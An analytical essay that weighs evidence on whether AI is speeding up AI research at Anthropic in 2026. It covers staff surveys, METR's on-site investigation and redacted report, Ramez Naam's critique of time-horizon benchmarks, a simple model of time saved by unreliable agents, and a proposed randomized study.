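An earlier Anthropic survey, in which staff reported a fourfold productivity gain from Mythos, raised similar doubts. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked what question staff had been given and how long they had spent answering it. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and concluded that a staff survey in it provided little evidence about risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and previous research, including METR's own trial with software developers,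 had shown that people judge such things badly.

METR (2026) also ran a survey, in which respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. They expected 2.5 times by March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group it looked at, perhaps because they knew about the trial.

OpenAI asked 101 research staff a better question, namely what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's people or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. Taken literally, the first answer means that the remaining 60% of the team, with agents, would do as much as the whole team without them. Each person would then be 1/0.6, or about 1.7, times as productive with agents, which is far below 12. The choice was hypothetical, but it made people compare agents with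 something whose value they knew.

Another approach starts from the amount of code. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day as they did in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, inferred that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. The inference assumes that each line is as good as before, and some of his colleagues disagree with it. The estimate also depends on how much additional code raises research output. If doubling the amount of code, with everything else unchanged, raises output by 26%, then eight times as much code, or three doublings, raises it by a factor of 1.26³, or about 2. If each doubling raises output by only 10%, the factor is 1.33.

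### METR's investigation at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR researchers worked at Anthropic with access to data that outsiders had never seen. METR's list of the data, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in his newsletter thezvi, includes the scores of unreleased models, measures of training compute, staff numbers, spending on agents, and about 15 interviews.

The central finding of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is that the scores of Anthropic's models on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judges more broadly that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

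The interval excludes 1, so the faster rise is unlikely to be due to chance, but the index may still be misleading. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that the index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks whose answers are easy to check. METR also warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. In May, Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, guessed in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's index contains more programming and agent tasks than Epoch AI's. Such an index could accelerate more than one that gives more weight to advanced mathematics.

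METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. It is confident that training compute did not start growing faster, and it thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025.

These figures imply that AI has made progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise have been, rather than twice as fast. If the old pace is 1 and the new one is 1.9, the pace has risen by 0.9. AI accounts for 80% of that rise, or 0.72, so without AI the pace would have been about 1.18, and 1.9 / 1.18 is about 1.6. The multiplier would be 1.2 if the new pace were only 1.5 times the old one and AI accounted for half of the rise, and 2.8 if the new pace were 2.8 times the old one and AI accounted for all of the rise.

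The multiplier in *AI 2027* compares progress with and without AI, so 1.6 is a better starting point for comparison than METR's 1.9, which Mowshowitz uses when he writes that events are several months ahead of the scenario. The multiplier also covers only algorithms, whereas an index rises because of added computing power too. Suppose that half of the progress without AI would have come from computing power, which AI did not affect. Algorithmic progress would then have to be about 2.2 times as fast to make total progress 1.6 times as fast. The two corrections nearly cancel, so if METR's estimate is right, *AI 2027* was roughly right about the multiplier for late 2026.

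METR found no sign of a serious bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, and it sees a significant risk of further acceleration. But it is not confident about this, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation. The finding is therefore weak evidence about whether r in Good's argument is above 1.

### Two ways of saying "less than two"

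Readers cannot check most of METR's reasoning. Its full report was about 100 pages long, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR says that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's are very unsure how to read it.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In his statement, which ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he gives two reasons for them: the information is commercially sensitive, and publishing what drives the speed-up could help other companies go faster. The second reason is serious if the speed-up is dangerous, but it also means the public will probably see less of the evidence when that evidence is stronger.

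METR accepts no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free access to models. Its conclusions are still testimony, but they are better evidence than Anthropic's word alone because METR reached them itself and could disclose whether redactions had affected them.

In August, Anthropic wrote in its public risk report that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, in which the company's central estimate was a speedup of just under 2x and it considered more than 2x plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the main indicators implied 1.97x. Anthropic's public statement was accurate, but a reader could reasonably have taken it to mean 1.3x. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR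 concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

A measurement this uncertain cannot distinguish 1.97 from 2.03, so a company should not treat 1.97 as safely below a threshold of 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

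### Naam's case against the benchmarks

Ramez Naam thinks that data from inside the companies support a much less dramatic story. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, he calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on research tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for unclear or impossible tasks and faulty tools. He then estimates what METR's method would give for the same models, using past data in which the 80% time horizon doubles with every five extra points on Epoch AI's index. The estimates are roughly 6 hours for Google and 9 hours for OpenAI, which are 41 and 33 times the figures from the companies' data.

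METR's interpretation of its graph explains much of this gap. METR times skilled people who are new to a task, and an expert who already knows the code may be up to ten times faster. OpenAI's classifier may have estimated how long tasks would take such an expert. A factor of ten would leave only a threefold to fourfold gap, or about two doublings. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, that is around seven months of progress. But ten is the top of the range, so the unexplained part could be much larger. Some of it probably arises because real tasks are messier than tasks a program can score.

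Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening. Between June and October, he finds, OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly than the forecasts implied. OpenAI's published rates allow a rough check. Treat "2–4 hours" as 2.8 hours and "4–8 hours" as 5.7, and fit the same S-shaped curve that METR uses:

| Horizon at OpenAI | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6 times |
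| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

A curve through two points is crude, and the 80% figures lie far outside the range of the data. The match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck, since his figure includes an adjustment. But the calculation suggests how both sides could be right. The agents became much better at long tasks, which raised the 50% horizon at a rate of one doubling every five months, but this hardly affected the length of task they complete reliably.

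The relevant horizon depends on the use. A company that wants to let agents work unsupervised for a day needs the 80% figure or a stricter one. On that measure, Naam is right that the popular graphs badly overstate what AI can do. For a researcher who checks the results, an agent that succeeds half the time may be good enough.

### Unreliable agents and faster research

Suppose a researcher has a task that would take 3 hours, and an agent has a 46% chance of completing it. Explaining the task and checking the result take half an hour in total. If the agent fails, the researcher does the task by hand. The expected time is

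0.5 + 0.54 × 3 = 2.12 hours,

so the researcher is about 1.4 times as fast, although the agent fails more often than it succeeds. If 20 minutes of guidance can rescue half of the failures, the expected time falls to 1.4 hours, and the researcher is more than twice as fast. OpenAI's September data suggest that such rescues are common, since people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful 4–8 hour tasks.

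In general, if the researcher does every failed task from the beginning, an agent saves time whenever

c < p × T,

where c is the time needed to explain and check the task, p the agent's chance of success, and T the time the task would take without it. Here p × T is 1.38 hours. If checking the agent's work took an hour and a half, it would make the researcher slower. The same success rate can therefore go with a gain at one company and none at another, which is one way to reconcile Google's conclusion with METR's at Anthropic. METR heard at Anthropic that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, not through work that it does entirely alone.

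Speeding up researchers does not speed up improvement in a company's models by the same amount. If experiments have to wait for computing power, faster researchers may only add to the queue of untested ideas. A steady gap between benchmarks and real work, however, would not affect the measured rate of progress, just as a constant error in the human task times would not change METR's doubling time.

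### Money as another explanation

According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. They leave open how much of it came from AI.

This seems to conflict with METR's finding that training compute did not start growing faster, but a company can also spend more on staff, data and small experiments. It can also spend more on AI agents, in which case the two explanations overlap. A researcher who uses $2,400 worth of agents a day adds to the company's inputs and also speeds up research with AI. To separate the explanations, somebody would have to estimate what the company would have achieved by spending the same money on people or computing power instead. If it would have achieved as much, most of the credit should go to the extra spending, because AI was just one of several ways to buy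 the same progress.

Naam suggests another cause, that Anthropic was partly catching up. A company behind the leaders can copy what already works, and its progress should slow once it catches up. This explanation becomes much less plausible if Anthropic's index keeps rising as fast while its models are ahead of everyone else's.

### What would have counted against the claim

The strongest falsifiable claim the evidence supports is something like "Between October 2025 and October 2026, AI made Anthropic's capability index rise at least 1.2 times as fast as it would have without AI." The evidence would have counted against this claim if the index had risen no faster than before, if it had risen faster only because training compute grew faster, or if teams that rarely use agents had sped up as much as teams that use them constantly.

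METR could have found either of the first two, but it found neither. Its researchers had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The result deserves some extra weight because it went against what informed people expected. But before the investigation began, nobody had published a rule for rejecting the claim, and the public evidence includes no comparison between teams.

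Outsiders can test parts of the claim. The estimate of 1.9 depends on unreleased models. Anthropic's earlier figure, published in its system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, left out the newest of those models and was 1.7. Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and no lasting change of pace. If Anthropic releases the newer models, anyone can run them on an independent index and check whether their scores fit an acceleration. If the scores fall back to the old trend, METR's main finding will look doubtful. Anyone can also repeat the NanoGPT test with newer models, since the code and the records are public. Outsiders can't recalculate OpenAI's success rates because the sessions are private, but OpenAI could let an independent group grade a random sample.

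### A better study

None of this evidence comes from an experiment in which AI researchers work with and without AI. Such an experiment would face the problem METR had with software developers, many of whom refused to give up their tools. A company could instead randomly assign research teams its newest model or one from a year earlier, while keeping their staff and computing power the same. This would measure how much a year of model improvement adds, which is close to what matters for Good's argument.

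The outcome should be the improvement that each team's ideas produce in a full-sized training run, and the people who assess it should not know which model the team used. The company should fix this measure in advance and count the cost of the agents. If progress typically varies between teams by 40% of the average, detecting a 30% difference with 80% power would take about 28 teams in each group. Fewer would be enough if every team worked under both conditions, in random order.

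Teams also share ideas, so a discovery made with the newer model may help the group with the older one and hide part of the difference. Researchers also adapt to restrictions. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models in August, the computing power used for them fell by 59% in a week, but increased use of other models made up for about 85% of the decline. A team that loses its best model may likewise switch to projects that need it less, so the study would have to record what each team worked on as well as how quickly it finished.
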